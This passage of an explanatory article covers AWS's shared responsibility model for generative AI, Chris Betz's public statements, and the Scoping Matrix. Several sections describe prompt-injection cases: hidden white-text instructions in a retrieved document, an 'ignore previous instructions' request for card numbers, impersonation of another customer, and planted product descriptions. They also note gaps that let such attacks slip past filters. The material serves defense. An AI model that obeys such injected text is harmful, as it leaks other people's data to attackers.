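# Chris Betz and AWS on the shared responsibility model for generative AI

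## Who Chris Betz is and what the shared responsibility model says

The shared responsibility model divides security work between Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and the customers who rent servers, storage and software from it. AWS protects the data centers and systems that run its services, and each customer protects what it builds and stores there. AWS has since extended the model to generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or code on request.

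Chris Betz ran AWS's security teams as its chief information security officer (CISO) from August 2023 to June 2025. In that job, he became one of the people who spoke publicly for the company about generative AI and security. He did not invent the shared responsibility model, and other people at AWS wrote the documents that apply it to AI in detail.

### Security of the cloud and security in the cloud

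Stephen Schmidt, an earlier security chief of AWS, summarized the model at a customer event in Australia in May 2012. He said AWS was responsible for security from "the hypervisor down to the concrete of the data center" (SiliconANGLE, 2012). A hypervisor is the software that splits one physical machine into several virtual ones, so that customers can share hardware without seeing each other's work. The customer was responsible for everything above it, such as the operating system, the applications and the network settings.

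AWS's current *Shared Responsibility Model* keeps that boundary and names each side. AWS is responsible for security *of* the cloud, which means protecting the hardware, software, networking and facilities that run its services. The customer is responsible for security *in* the cloud, and how much that involves depends on which services the customer picks, how it connects them to its other systems, and which laws apply to its business.

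How much the customer is responsible for can vary widely between services. Amazon EC2 rents out virtual servers, and the customer has to maintain the "guest" operating system on each one, while AWS runs the "host" system underneath. Amazon S3, which stores files, and Amazon DynamoDB, a database, are managed services. The customer sends data to an address and retrieves it from there, without seeing the machine behind it.

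| Duty | Virtual server (EC2) | Managed storage or database (S3, DynamoDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware and physical network | AWS | AWS |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | AWS | AWS |
| Operating system that the service or application runs on, with its security patches | Customer | AWS |
| Storage or database software | Customer, if it installs any | AWS |
| Firewall settings on the server | Customer | No server for the customer to configure |
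| Classifying the data and choosing its encryption | Customer | Customer |
| Deciding who may read or change the data | Customer | Customer |

If someone discovers a serious flaw in a widely used operating system, a company that keeps its records in a database on EC2 must patch its own servers, while AWS patches the hosts below them. A company that uses DynamoDB has nothing to patch in the database, because AWS runs the whole stack. But if either company gives every employee permission to read the records, the mistake is the customer's. A slide in an AWS (2023) presentation gives the general rule, ranging services from "more customizable" to "less customizable" and showing the customer's responsibility shrinking along the way. The last two rows of the table remain the customer's responsibility across the whole range.

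AWS mostly uses "shared" to mean that each party does its own task, although the word can suggest that both work on the same one. Its standard example of a shared control (a measure that reduces a risk) is patching. AWS fixes flaws in its infrastructure, and customers fix flaws in their guest systems and applications. Staff training is also shared, since each company trains its own employees. Customers inherit some controls entirely from AWS, such as the locks and power supply of a data center. They are solely responsible for others, such as keeping certain data inside a particular security zone.

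### The Capital One breach

AWS itself decided which responsibilities are its own and which are its customers', so it is useful to see whom an outside authority blamed when something went wrong. The best-known case from before generative AI involves Capital One, a US bank that had moved its computing to AWS.

In July 2019 Capital One disclosed that an intruder had reached the personal data of about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. According to MSSP Alert's *Capital One Financial Seeks New CISO After Security Breach*, the breach involved a misconfigured web application firewall on AWS. This type of firewall inspects requests to a web application and is supposed to block harmful ones. Most of the stolen data came from credit card applications and included names, addresses, dates of birth and self-reported income. American Banker's *Capital One released from consent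 order related to 2019 data breach* reported that the intruder also obtained about 144,700 Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and 1 million Canadian social insurance numbers.

AWS told the press that its systems had "functioned as designed", which is consistent with its shared responsibility model. Under that model, the settings of a firewall in front of a customer's application belong to security in the cloud, and a service can work as AWS designed it while a customer's configuration leaves the data exposed.

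In August 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, fined two Capital One banking subsidiaries a total of $80 million. It did not fine AWS. In its *Consent Order* (2020), the OCC found that in or around 2015, well before the intrusion, the bank failed to set up effective risk assessment before moving its technology to the cloud. The OCC found that the bank then failed to manage the risks of the new environment, including in the design of certain network security controls, the measures against data loss and the handling of alerts. It also found that the bank's internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and that the board in some cases took no effective action to hold managers to account for concerns the auditors did raise. Capital One agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

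The regulator's complaint was much broader than one badly configured firewall. The OCC treated the move to the cloud as a risk that the bank had to understand and govern, and it did not accept anywhere in its findings that renting the infrastructure had passed that duty to someone else. This fits AWS's model well, but it supports AWS less than it may seem to. The OCC was acting as the bank's supervisor, and its order named neither AWS nor the breach. It made no finding on whether AWS could have designed its services so that a customer's mistake did less damage. The link between the penalty and the intrusion comes from other sources, such as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020), which described the action as the first significant OCC penalty against a bank in connection with a data breach.

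Betz ran security at Capital One, but only after the breach. In September 2018 the telecommunications company CenturyLink (2018) announced that he had joined as its chief security officer, and he was still there when the breach happened. Capital One's CISO at the time was Michael Johnson, who had held the job since 2017 and whom the bank later moved to an advisory role, as Fox Business' *Capital One demotes chief information security officer after data breach* reported. In May 2020 Claims Journal (2020) wrote that the bank had recently hired Betz from CenturyLink. The bank was still dealing with its regulators when he arrived.

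### From customer to provider

Betz had worked in security at Microsoft, Apple and the National Security Agency, but when he explains his view of the model, he brings up his job at Capital One. The bank was an AWS customer and depended heavily on it because it had closed its own data centers. In AWS's *How CISOs are Stepping into the Role of Business Leadership*, an interview with a colleague, Betz said he kept realizing during those years how much the bank's work relied on the security of AWS. He said he joined AWS because he wanted to be part of the system he had been trusting.

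After Betz joined AWS in August 2023, he said in a profile on its security blog that a customer who relies on a partner for significant parts of its security needs "a lot of trust, a lot of partnership across the shared responsibility model". He said the customer also needs a steady focus on what is being done to keep sensitive data secure, and that the experience reminded him to reduce complexity for customers.

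Betz's emphasis differs from that of the formal model, which divides duties between AWS and the customer. He describes a customer's CISO as depending every day on work that AWS does. The customer cannot walk through AWS's data centers or patch its hypervisors, so it has to rely on AWS's documents and record. Betz was speaking on his employer's blog, to an audience that AWS wants to keep, and vendors like the word "partnership", but the dependence is real. Capital One's earlier history also shows that trusting the provider, even with good reason, does not secure the settings that the customer controls.

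Amy Herzog replaced Betz in June 2025 after serving as CISO for several other Amazon businesses, including devices and advertising, according to IT Brew's *AWS doubles down on IAM and network protection capabilities at re:Inforce* (2025). Betz has since become CISO of Google Cloud, a direct competitor. In July 2026, he gave his first interview in that job, to Poireault (2026) for *Google Cloud’s New CISO Chris Betz on Integrating AI in Cyber Defenses*. His statements there don't represent AWS's position, nor do AWS documents from after June 2025 represent his.

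### Who wrote what

Betz's author page on the AWS security blog lists six posts, which contain very little about the shared responsibility model for AI. The profile just quoted mentions the model by name and discusses AI a few paragraphs later, but doesn't connect the two. Two more posts are invitations to the 2024 and 2025 editions of re:Inforce, AWS's annual security conference. In an April 2024 post on AWS's security culture, Betz used the phrase "in the security of the cloud and in the cloud" once, in passing, while explaining how AWS uses mathematical logic to detect misconfigurations. *Introducing the AWS Trust Center*, from February 2025, announces a website about AWS's own security practices. None of the other five assigns an AI-related duty to AWS or its customers.

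The sixth post, from October 2024, is not about generative AI either, but it is the most interesting of them for the shared responsibility model. In it Betz described Sonaris, an internal tool that AWS uses to detect and block suspicious scanning of its network. AWS developed it after noticing in 2017 that attackers were hunting for S3 storage that customers had accidentally opened to the public. Customers are responsible for those permissions under the model, but AWS chose to block the scans anyway. Betz reported that Sonaris had denied more than 27 billion attempts to find such storage in the previous 12 months. He added that the tool reduces the risk without removing it. A customer whose files are open to the public still has to close them. The division of responsibility therefore doesn't stop a provider from doing a good deal to reduce the harm from a customer's mistake, even though fixing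 the mistake remains the customer's job.

Betz came closer to addressing AI in an article Amazon published around the time of the 2024 conference, in which he talked about putting customers in control of their data.

Matt Saner and colleagues introduced the detailed framework, the Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix, in *Securing generative AI* in October 2023, two months after Betz arrived. It sorts uses of generative AI into five scopes by how much the customer controls. Its most prominent presentation was in the keynote at re:Inforce in June 2024. Betz opened the keynote and spoke about security culture, programming languages and ways of proving that software is correct, as Pluralsight's *AWS re:Inforce* (2024) reported. Schmidt, by then chief security officer of all of Amazon, covered generative AI and explained the five scopes, according to Pluralsight's *How to create a flywheel for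 generative AI security operations* (2024). In *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, Aaron Brown later helped extend the idea to AI systems that act on their own. Betz's only documented connection with the first matrix is that he led security at AWS while the company was promoting it.

### The vocabulary of generative AI

The choice of service affects how AWS and the customer divide responsibility for generative AI, much as it does for servers and databases. AWS's customer guidance page *Generative AI* distinguishes between using a managed service, where the provider does more of the work of running the service and the model, and building one's own. However, the parts of a generative AI system have different names from those of servers and databases. In an example from AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* that includes most of these parts, a company builds a customer support chatbot on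 Claude, a model made by Anthropic, and reaches it through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several companies.

Claude is a **foundation model**, a large model trained on broad data, on which others build applications. Anthropic is the **model provider**, the company that trained it, while AWS runs the service that hosts it and the customer builds the chatbot. The arrangement used to have only two parties, AWS and the customer. AWS therefore advises anyone who uses such a service to find out how the model provider, or the provider of the environment the model runs in, stores and uses what they type.

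A **prompt** is everything that the application sends to the model in one request. Besides the user's question, it usually contains the company's standing instructions and any data that the application adds. **Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)** is a common way of adding data. The application looks up relevant documents, such as the returns policy and the customer's last order, and puts them into the prompt for the model to use in its answer. **Fine-tuning**, unlike RAG, changes the model itself by training it further on the company's own data. AWS gives the example of a medical model that learns to summarize patient records in the style that doctors expect.

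**Prompt injection** is an attack in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. The attacker may type the text into the chat or hide it in a document that the application later retrieves. AWS compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody enters database commands where a website expects ordinary text such as a name. In both attacks, the system treats input that should be data as a command.

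An **agent** is an AI system that uses software tools to act as well as to answer questions. The support chatbot would become one if the company let it issue refunds or change a delivery address. AWS says agents can carry out tasks independently, keep a lasting memory and interact with a company's other systems. The permissions a customer grants an agent therefore determine what it can change as well as what it can read.

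## What AWS says it secures and what Betz tells customers to secure

In early 2024, a few months after he joined AWS, Betz gave two interviews about using generative AI securely. He didn't mention the shared responsibility model by name in either, but his advice divides responsibilities the same way. AWS protects the customer's data while the AI model runs, and the customer decides which data to use, how to build the application and how far to trust the answers.

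### Betz's three questions

Betz told Gross in *AWS CISO*, an interview for the security news site Dark Reading, that any conversation about AI needs to start with the idea that "your data is your data". A company still owns and controls its records when it uses them with a model on AWS. In CRN's *AWS AI-Powered Security To ‘Accelerate’ Over Next Year*, Betz said Bedrock treats customers' data the way AWS's older services do.

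He then asks customers about the data they bring to the model, the data in their prompts and responses, and whether they can trust the response for its purpose. All three questions apply to the support chatbot on Claude. If the company fine-tunes the model on old support conversations, it needs to know where it keeps them, who can read them and how the training uses them. Even without fine-tuning, it sends names, addresses and orders to the model whenever the application adds them to a prompt. Betz warned that companies put some of their most sensitive data in prompts.

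How far customers should trust a model's answer depends on how they use it. An employee can correct a bad draft before sending it, but a wrong decision about a refund may take effect immediately. Betz told CRN that a model's lifelike language can be a problem when people base decisions on it. This extends "security" beyond keeping secrets, which he defended to Gross by saying that the purpose of security is for people to trust their computer systems.

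When CRN asked what customers should focus on, Betz replied, "Models don't stand alone, they sit within an application." The application controls who can log in, which records are fetched and what happens to the response. Betz advised customers to secure the whole application with tools their developers already know, such as AWS's account structure and access permissions. He also told Cybersecurity Dive that generative AI needs the same consistent data governance, access management and logging as other technology. AWS sells most of those tools, so the company benefits from this advice, but the advice is sound because a model can't disclose a record that the application never gave it.

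Betz also told Gross that generative AI models are code and, like other code, can have weaknesses, so they need an environment with defenses. But a programmer can often trace an ordinary software flaw to a few lines and rewrite them, while a model's behavior comes from a huge set of numbers produced by training. A customer who rents a model can't repair it and has to rely on the defenses around it. When Gross asked how AWS protects against attacks such as prompt injection, Betz talked about AWS's long experience with AI and its intelligence on attackers, but didn't describe a defense against prompt injection itself.

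### Protecting the place where the model runs

AWS has the best outside evidence for the security of Nitro, the hardware and software underneath its EC2 virtual servers. It designed Nitro so that AWS employees cannot log in to the physical machine or read the memory of a customer's server. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS wrote in 2024 that the same protection applies to servers with the specialized chips that run AI models, and it has put the promise into its service terms.

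In late 2022, AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review Nitro's architecture, focusing on specific claims by AWS (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). AWS vice president Liguori reported in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine those claims. However, NCC Group did not assess the Nitro hypervisor or firmware, so its report supports the claim that the design keeps AWS employees out but doesn't establish that the code is free of flaws.

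Bedrock customers never see the server, so they also depend on AWS's claims about the service. AWS runs each model provider's models in a separate account that the provider can't enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. So Anthropic, which supplies Claude for the support chatbot, can't access the account where Claude runs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* says that if the company fine-tunes a model, AWS makes a private copy for the company.

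AWS has since extended Nitro's approach to Mantle, the engine that runs Bedrock's models. In AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, Liguori wrote that Mantle has no remote login tools and accepts only software that AWS has signed and verified. He cited no outside review of it. Auditors do examine Bedrock as a whole, and AWS lists it as meeting SOC 2 Type II, a standard report on whether a company's controls worked over a given period. AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) announced audits of 188 services for the year to March 2026 but did not list the individual tests. Customers can download the SOC 2 report and look for the tests that cover Bedrock. Unless they find one that checks whether model providers are kept from seeing prompts, they must rely on AWS's own statement that this protection works.

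AWS also encrypts Bedrock data in storage and in transit, and customers can choose to manage the keys themselves. Readers can again check the SOC audits for outside confirmation. Encryption protects against someone who copies a disk or taps a connection, but the model can still reveal data to the wrong user because it has to process the text unencrypted to answer.

PrivateLink, which Betz recommended in comments to CRN, connects a customer's systems to Bedrock through a private network route. AWS extended it to a second Bedrock address in February (AWS, 2026). The customer has to set up the connection and can check its own end, but relies on AWS and its auditors to check the other. PrivateLink doesn't block an attacker who types into a customer's chatbot, because the application forwards that message over the private route like any other.

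AWS's broadest claim is that neither it nor the model provider can read prompts and responses. In December 2024, AWS said without qualification that Bedrock didn't store or log them, in a passage the software developer Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. AWS has since made exceptions. Under AWS's *Data retention* rules, customers who use Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must let AWS keep prompts and responses for up to 30 days and let its staff review them, unless AWS has exempted them. AWS says the model provider requires the review but doesn't receive the data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that AWS keeps suspicious traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days for automated checks, and that it may review images that appear to show child sexual abuse.

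Most models don't require human review, and Bedrock refuses requests to the Fable models until the customer changes a setting. The customer still has a choice, as Betz's premise implies, but whether "nobody at AWS can read it" is true now depends on the model. AWS has also changed its rules before. An earlier version of its *Data retention* described a setting, required for certain models, that let Bedrock share data with their providers. AWS now says it shares nothing with them, and keeps the setting only for customers who already use it.

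### Protecting how the model behaves

These protections secure the environment the model runs in, but they don't control what it writes in response to a prompt. Even if they all worked perfectly, the chatbot could give one shopper another shopper's address.

AWS says in *Prompt injection security* that it secures the Bedrock service and that customers are responsible for preventing prompt injection. It compares this to its database services, where AWS secures the database engine and customers prevent SQL injection in their own applications.

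The comparison with SQL injection shows how responsibility is divided, but it makes the customer's task look easier than it is. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which mark input as data so that the database never runs it as a command. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate data from instructions, because both reach them as text. In a 2024 post on security controls, AWS advised customers to assume that prompt injection can succeed and to limit the damage it could do.

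The model provider also affects behavior through training and built-in filters. Customers usually can't change those filters, as AWS noted in the same post, but they can choose another model. AWS wants security chiefs to help make that choice because the built-in protections vary between providers.

### Protections that AWS supplies and customers configure

AWS writes and runs some security software that protects an application only after the customer has set it up. The main example for generative AI is Bedrock Guardrails, which filters what goes into a model and what comes out. Betz told CRN that AWS developed it from tools built for its own use of language models, and he called it a good starting place to which customers might add their own protections.

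AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six kinds of filter:

- Content filters look for categories such as hate, violence and prompt attacks.
- Denied topics block subjects that the customer names, such as investment advice.
- Word filters block exact words or phrases.
- Sensitive information filters block or mask personal data.
- Contextual grounding checks compare a response with its source documents.
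- Automated Reasoning checks test a response against logical rules.

The customer chooses the filters, sets the strength of the prompt attack filter from none to high, and decides whether to block an attack or only record it. For some types of request, developers must put tags around the user's text so that the filter can tell it apart from the customer's own instructions. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that without the tags, the filter doesn't check those requests for prompt attacks.

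Tagging only the user's text can also let an attack through. Guardrails doesn't check anything outside the tags, and AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* suggests leaving material the customer considers safe, including knowledge bases, untagged. But AWS's *Safeguard your generative AI workloads from prompt injections* gives an example in which someone uploads a supplement to an employee handbook that contains instructions to reveal salaries, written in white text on a white background. When an employee later asks about pay, the chatbot retrieves the document and may follow the hidden instructions. If the developer has tagged only the employee's question, Guardrails doesn't check the retrieved document.

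The filters also make mistakes. AWS advertises that Guardrails blocks up to 88% of harmful content, but this is the company's own maximum figure, and it doesn't measure prompt injection separately. AWS also describes personal data detection as probabilistic. An attacker whose message is blocked can reword it and try again.

Since April 2026, AWS has let a company's central security team impose one Bedrock guardrail on all of the company's accounts and have it check all content, whether or not it is tagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*. The team still has to create and attach the guardrail.

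### The credit card example

AWS combined these protections in its *AI Security Framework* in 2026, after Betz had left. In its example, a user sends a chatbot a seemingly routine question with a hidden instruction to ignore earlier ones, accept that the sender is the chief executive and show all credit card numbers. AWS describes ten controls that could stop the attack or limit the damage.

| Control | What it should do | What the customer must set up |
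|---|---|---|
| 1. Cognito, a sign-in service | Confirm who the user is | Connect it to the application and require a second proof of identity |
| 2. Network Firewall and AWS WAF, a web application firewall | Restrict routes to the model and block known injection patterns | Install both and choose their rules |
| 3. Identity and Access Management (IAM) and network endpoint policies | Limit who can call the model and reach the data | Write the permissions |
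| 4. Guardrails on input | Catch the injected instruction | Create the guardrail, attach it and tag user text where necessary |
| 5. AgentCore policies, written in the Cedar language | Refuse the agent's request to the payments database | Write rules for each tool and data source |
| 6. Key Management Service and Secrets Manager | Limit who can decrypt card data and make stolen passwords expire | Set permissions for the keys and schedule password changes |
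| 7. Automated Reasoning and contextual grounding checks | Catch invented card numbers | Supply the rules and approved sources |
| 8. Guardrails on output | Remove card numbers from the answer | Choose which personal data to block or mask |
| 9. Network Firewall on outgoing traffic | Block unapproved destinations | List the approved ones and turn on inspection of encrypted traffic |
| 10. GuardDuty, CloudTrail and CloudWatch | Detect and record unusual activity | Turn on detection and logging, and set alarms |

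AWS runs the services behind all ten controls, and the customer must set something up for each one. AWS says many of the basic controls take only hours or days to put in place. Switching them on may be that quick, but deciding which employees, programs and agents need which records can take a company much longer.

The ten controls are also less independent than they look. Controls 4, 7 and 8 all belong to Guardrails, so a developer who forgets to attach it may lose all three. Requiring users to sign in doesn't stop an attacker who has a genuine account. AWS notes that control 7 catches only invented card numbers, and it relies on the Cedar rules to prevent the agent from retrieving real ones. CloudTrail records that somebody called the model but not what they wrote, so a company that wants to read the prompt afterward must also turn on Bedrock's logs. GuardDuty's newer protection for AI services,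 which can detect prompt injection, was still in preview in July 2026, and customers had to enable it, as the Japanese cloud company Classmethod's *[Update] GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services* (2026) showed.

The permissions in controls 3, 5 and 6 are the strongest part of the design because they don't depend on detecting an attack. If the chatbot may read only the product catalog, it can't fetch card numbers, however someone words the request. AWS's 2024 post on security controls applies the same principle to a chatbot that looks up a shopper's past orders. But AWS enforces whatever rules the customer writes. If the company has given the agent access to the payments database, the Cedar rules will let the request through, and AWS could say, as it did after the Capital One breach, that its systems functioned as designed.

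AWS has contradicted itself about the web application firewall in control 2. In the 2026 framework, it says the firewall blocks known injection patterns and rejects the malicious message before it reaches the model. In the 2024 post, it told customers that these firewalls don't protect against prompt injection, because they look for misplaced code and an injected prompt is ordinary language. AWS took a middle position in its January 2025 update on prompt injection, saying customers could write firewall rules to filter very long inputs and known malicious strings.

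A firewall rule can catch the exact words "ignore previous instructions", but it will probably miss the same request in different words or another language. It also won't detect an instruction hidden in a document that the application retrieves from the company's own files. Customers can use the firewall to stop crude or automated attempts, but they shouldn't rely on it to reject the message in AWS's example.

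### How much customers should have to configure

One objection is that this leaves customers too much to get right. KodeKloud's *Securing Amazon Bedrock and SageMaker Endpoints* cites a 2025 report by Tenable, a company that sells security products. Tenable found that 14.3% of organizations using Bedrock training storage had at least one storage container without AWS's block on public access, and that 91% of users of SageMaker, AWS's service for building models, had at least one workspace with root access (full administrative control) enabled by default. The second finding is more awkward for AWS because those customers had kept its default setting.

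Google Cloud promotes a rival idea that it calls "shared fate". The provider should go beyond its formal duties and actively help secure the customer's setup, for instance with safe defaults and ready-made configurations.

Betz's answer to the problem in his AWS interviews was similar to shared fate, though he didn't discuss shared fate itself. He told CRN in 2024 that he wanted security built in wherever possible, and that he was better off the easier he could make it for customers to be secure. In CRN's *AWS CISO On Cybersecurity ‘Baked Into’ Chips, Security Services And Marketplace*, a 2025 interview, he gave the example of a one-click setting that keeps everything in a private network off the public internet. Before that, customers had to configure each service separately. He also described a change that lets companies remove the all-powerful root credentials from their individual accounts,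 so nobody has to guard them.

This works well when nearly every customer wants the same thing. AWS can encrypt everybody's data without asking, but it can't know whether a particular chatbot needs to read the payments database, so the customer will always have to write some of the rules. The tags in Guardrails are different because AWS chose what happens when a developer leaves them out, which is that the filter doesn't check some requests for prompt attacks. Its 2026 option to check everything shows that it can offer a safer setting.

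## How the Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix divides control

The more of an AI system a customer controls, the more of it the customer has to secure. An employee who asks a public chatbot for slogans controls only the prompt, while a company that trains its own model controls nearly everything above the hardware. The Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix sorts these uses into five scopes, from Scope 1, where the customer owns the least of the model and its data, to Scope 5, where it owns the most.

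### The five scopes

AWS defines the scopes as follows:

- **Scope 1, consumer application:** Staff use a public generative AI service, free or paid, under the provider's ordinary terms. They can't see or change the model or its training data.
- **Scope 2, enterprise application:** The organization uses another company's business software with generative AI features, under an agreement between the two companies. AWS's example is a scheduling program that helps draft meeting agendas.
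- **Scope 3, pre-trained model:** The organization builds its own application on a foundation model that another company has trained. The support chatbot on Claude belongs here.
- **Scope 4, fine-tuned model:** The organization trains an existing foundation model further on its own data and builds its application on the result.
- **Scope 5, self-trained model:** The organization trains a model from scratch on data that it owns or acquires.

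In *Secure Development of GenAI Systems* (2024), Amazon security director Ryland placed ChatGPT in Scope 1, Salesforce's Einstein in Scope 2 and Amazon's Titan models in Scope 5.

In March 2024, Saner's colleagues published diagrams showing who controls each part of the system. The table below combines them. "Provider" means the company that supplies the application in Scopes 1 and 2, and the company that supplies the model in Scopes 3 and 4.

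| Scope | Customer's data | Application | Fine-tuning data | Model and its training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Consumer application | Customer | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| 2. Enterprise application | Customer | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| 3. Pre-trained model | Customer | Customer | None | Provider |
| 4. Fine-tuned model | Customer | Customer | Customer | Provider for the original model, customer for the fine-tuned version |
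| 5. Self-trained model | Customer | Customer | Customer, if it uses any | Customer |

In Scope 1, customers' only control over their data is deciding what to send. In a separate post about privacy, Saner's colleagues noted that many large organizations ban consumer applications because they can't control who sees the data afterward.

Scopes 1 and 2 have the same entries in the table because the difference between them is contractual. An employee's use of a chatbot through a paid personal subscription is still in Scope 1, since the employer has no agreement with the provider. If the employer signs an enterprise agreement for the same chatbot, the use moves to Scope 2, even though the software may work the same way.

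An enterprise agreement lets the customer negotiate, but it doesn't guarantee good terms. According to the privacy post, most Scope 2 providers want to train their models on customers' data, and customers will probably consent by default when they accept the terms. A company can also enter Scope 2 without buying anything new if a supplier adds AI features to software the company already uses. AWS advises checking whether the existing agreement covers those features and asking whether the supplier shares data with other model providers.

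### Five security disciplines

AWS lists five security disciplines that apply in every scope:

- Governance and compliance covers the policies, procedures and reporting that an organization needs.
- Legal and privacy covers the laws and contracts that apply to the system.
- Risk management means identifying threats and choosing responses to them.
- Controls are the security measures that carry out those responses.
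- Resilience means keeping the application available when something fails.

Legal and privacy work differs considerably between scopes. In Scope 1, a company can read the provider's terms, watch for changes and tell its staff what they may enter. Saner's colleagues recommend treating all inputs and outputs as public but advise against outright bans, which can drive employees to personal devices that the company can't monitor. In Scope 2, the company's lawyers can negotiate where the provider stores data and whether it may use the data for training.

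In Scope 3, AWS tells customers to check both the service provider's terms and the model provider's. Scope 4 adds questions about the fine-tuning data, such as who owns it and whether someone could later demand its deletion. In Scope 5, the customer writes the terms for any outside users of its model.

### Scope 3: a shopper asks for someone else's orders

The company with the support chatbot controls the application and its customers' records, while Anthropic controls Claude and its training data. Saner's colleagues use a similar chatbot to explain how a company can protect those records. A shopper, customer X, tells the chatbot to pretend that X is customer Y and to give details of Y's last ten orders. In the design they recommend, the request proceeds like this:

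1. X signs in, and the application records who X is.
2. The model interprets the message and asks for a call to the company's order service, OrderHistory.
3. The software making the call attaches X's identity.
4. OrderHistory checks that identity and returns only orders that X may see.
5. The model receives X's own orders and summarizes them.

Even if the prompt injection succeeds completely and Claude replies as if it were talking to Y, it has only X's orders to summarize. If X gets the chatbot to request another action, such as a change to Y's order, the service that handles it checks X's identity again and rejects the request.

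The design depends on where the identity in step 3 comes from. AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* recommends keeping the user's identifying information separate from the prompt. If a developer let the model fill in the customer number, X's message could change that number to Y's, and OrderHistory would return Y's orders. Betz's advice to secure the whole application applies here because the check that protects Y is in ordinary software outside the model.

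X's own record may also contain data X shouldn't see, such as the internal fraud score in AWS's example. A developer could instruct the model to keep the score secret, but Saner's colleagues recommend removing it before the application builds the prompt. They say customers should assume that prompt injection will succeed and that a user can view the entire prompt and make the model write anything.

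The Bedrock user guide makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection. AWS recommends input checks, security testing and, for agents, a preliminary prompt that has a model check whether the user's message is safe. These measures can stop some attacks, but customers can't guarantee that they will prevent prompt injection, which AWS tells them to expect.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called comparing prompt injection to SQL injection "dangerous" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. He argued that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and he recommended ordinary software safeguards that limit what the system can do, which is how OrderHistory protects Y. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he wrote, the task may not suit a language model.

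The identity check also has a limit that doesn't appear in AWS's example, where the attacker is the signed-in user. If a dishonest seller hides instructions in a product description and the chatbot retrieves it while helping X, any call that follows carries X's genuine identity. The services will therefore allow whatever X could do, including changing X's delivery address.

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. The chatbot would therefore lose access to X's account while it reads the seller's description. This would protect X but make the chatbot less useful, since shoppers often want help that combines product information with their own orders.

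### Scope 4: data that the company can't take back

The company might next fine-tune a model on old support conversations so that the chatbot answers in the company's style. The company still needs the identity check from Scope 3, and it also controls the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuned model. A health company may also have to move to Scope 4 or 5 if its chatbot must use anatomical terms that the model provider's built-in filters block.

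An administrator can find and delete one customer's record in a database because each record is stored separately. Fine-tuning instead uses conversations to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Many conversations affect the same weights, so nobody can find one shopper's complaint in the model and erase it.

To remove the complaint, the company must delete it from the fine-tuning data and fine-tune the model again. It can start from the original foundation model, so it doesn't have to repeat the provider's much larger training run, but Saner's colleagues still call the process costly and cumbersome. Corrections also require repeating the fine-tuning; in their example, a model trained on customers' past vacation destinations would need it if a country changed its name.

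This becomes a legal problem when the data is about people. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives individuals the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. AWS says that the only fully effective way to remove data from a model is to train a new version without it, and that this is impractical when the data is a small fraction of the total. A company that receives erasure requests every week can't sensibly fine-tune its model that often.

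Developers also can't control which parts of a fine-tuned model's training data each user can draw on. Saner's colleagues describe a model trained on websites about both skydiving and scuba diving. If a user asks for the best places to dive near Los Angeles, the answer may mention either sport, and no permission setting can confine the model to what it learned from the skydiving sites. A developer can ask for skydiving in the prompt, but AWS warns against relying on a prompt as a security control.

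In the support chatbot, this could bypass the protection from Scope 3. If Y gave a new home address in one of the old conversations, the model might repeat it to X. OrderHistory couldn't prevent this, because the chatbot would get the address from the model's weights without having to request it.

The company therefore has to control access to the model as a whole. AWS recommends classifying the model at the level of its most sensitive training data, and letting only people cleared for that level use it. On Bedrock, a customer can encrypt a fine-tuned model with its own key, so that a program needs permission both to call the model and to use the key. These measures can work for an internal tool whose users may all read the same patient records, but they don't help with a public chatbot that any shopper can use.

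Leaving personal data out of fine-tuning is safer for a public chatbot. The company can remove names, addresses and order numbers from the old conversations and use the rest to teach the model the company's style. It can keep the personal details in its database and retrieve them when the shopper they belong to asks. If Y later demands erasure, the company can delete Y's record from the database without changing the model, though it also has to check its logs for copies.

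### Scope 5: the customer becomes the model provider

If the company trains its own model from scratch, it takes on the security work that the model provider did in the other scopes. Saner's colleagues expect few organizations to do this for generative AI because of the cost and the amount of data it takes. The company's new duties include:

- choosing and collecting the training data, removing biased or objectionable material, and keeping the data up to date
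- filtering harmful content during training and use, where the application needs it
- adding safeguards for responsible use and meeting any legal obligations of a model developer
- telling the model's users how the company will use and store their data
- monitoring prompts and responses for abuse, if the company sets rules for users

In return, the company knows exactly what data went into the model, which Saner's colleagues say no other scope fully allows. But it still can't delete individual records from the model or restrict them by user, and that limitation now covers the whole training set. The chatbot still needs OrderHistory to check who is asking, because a model the company trains itself can also be vulnerable to prompt injection.

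AWS describes the customer as controlling the entire scope, but the matrix leaves out the infrastructure. If the customer trains and runs its model on AWS servers, AWS still protects the buildings, the hardware and the hypervisor.

### Control and liability

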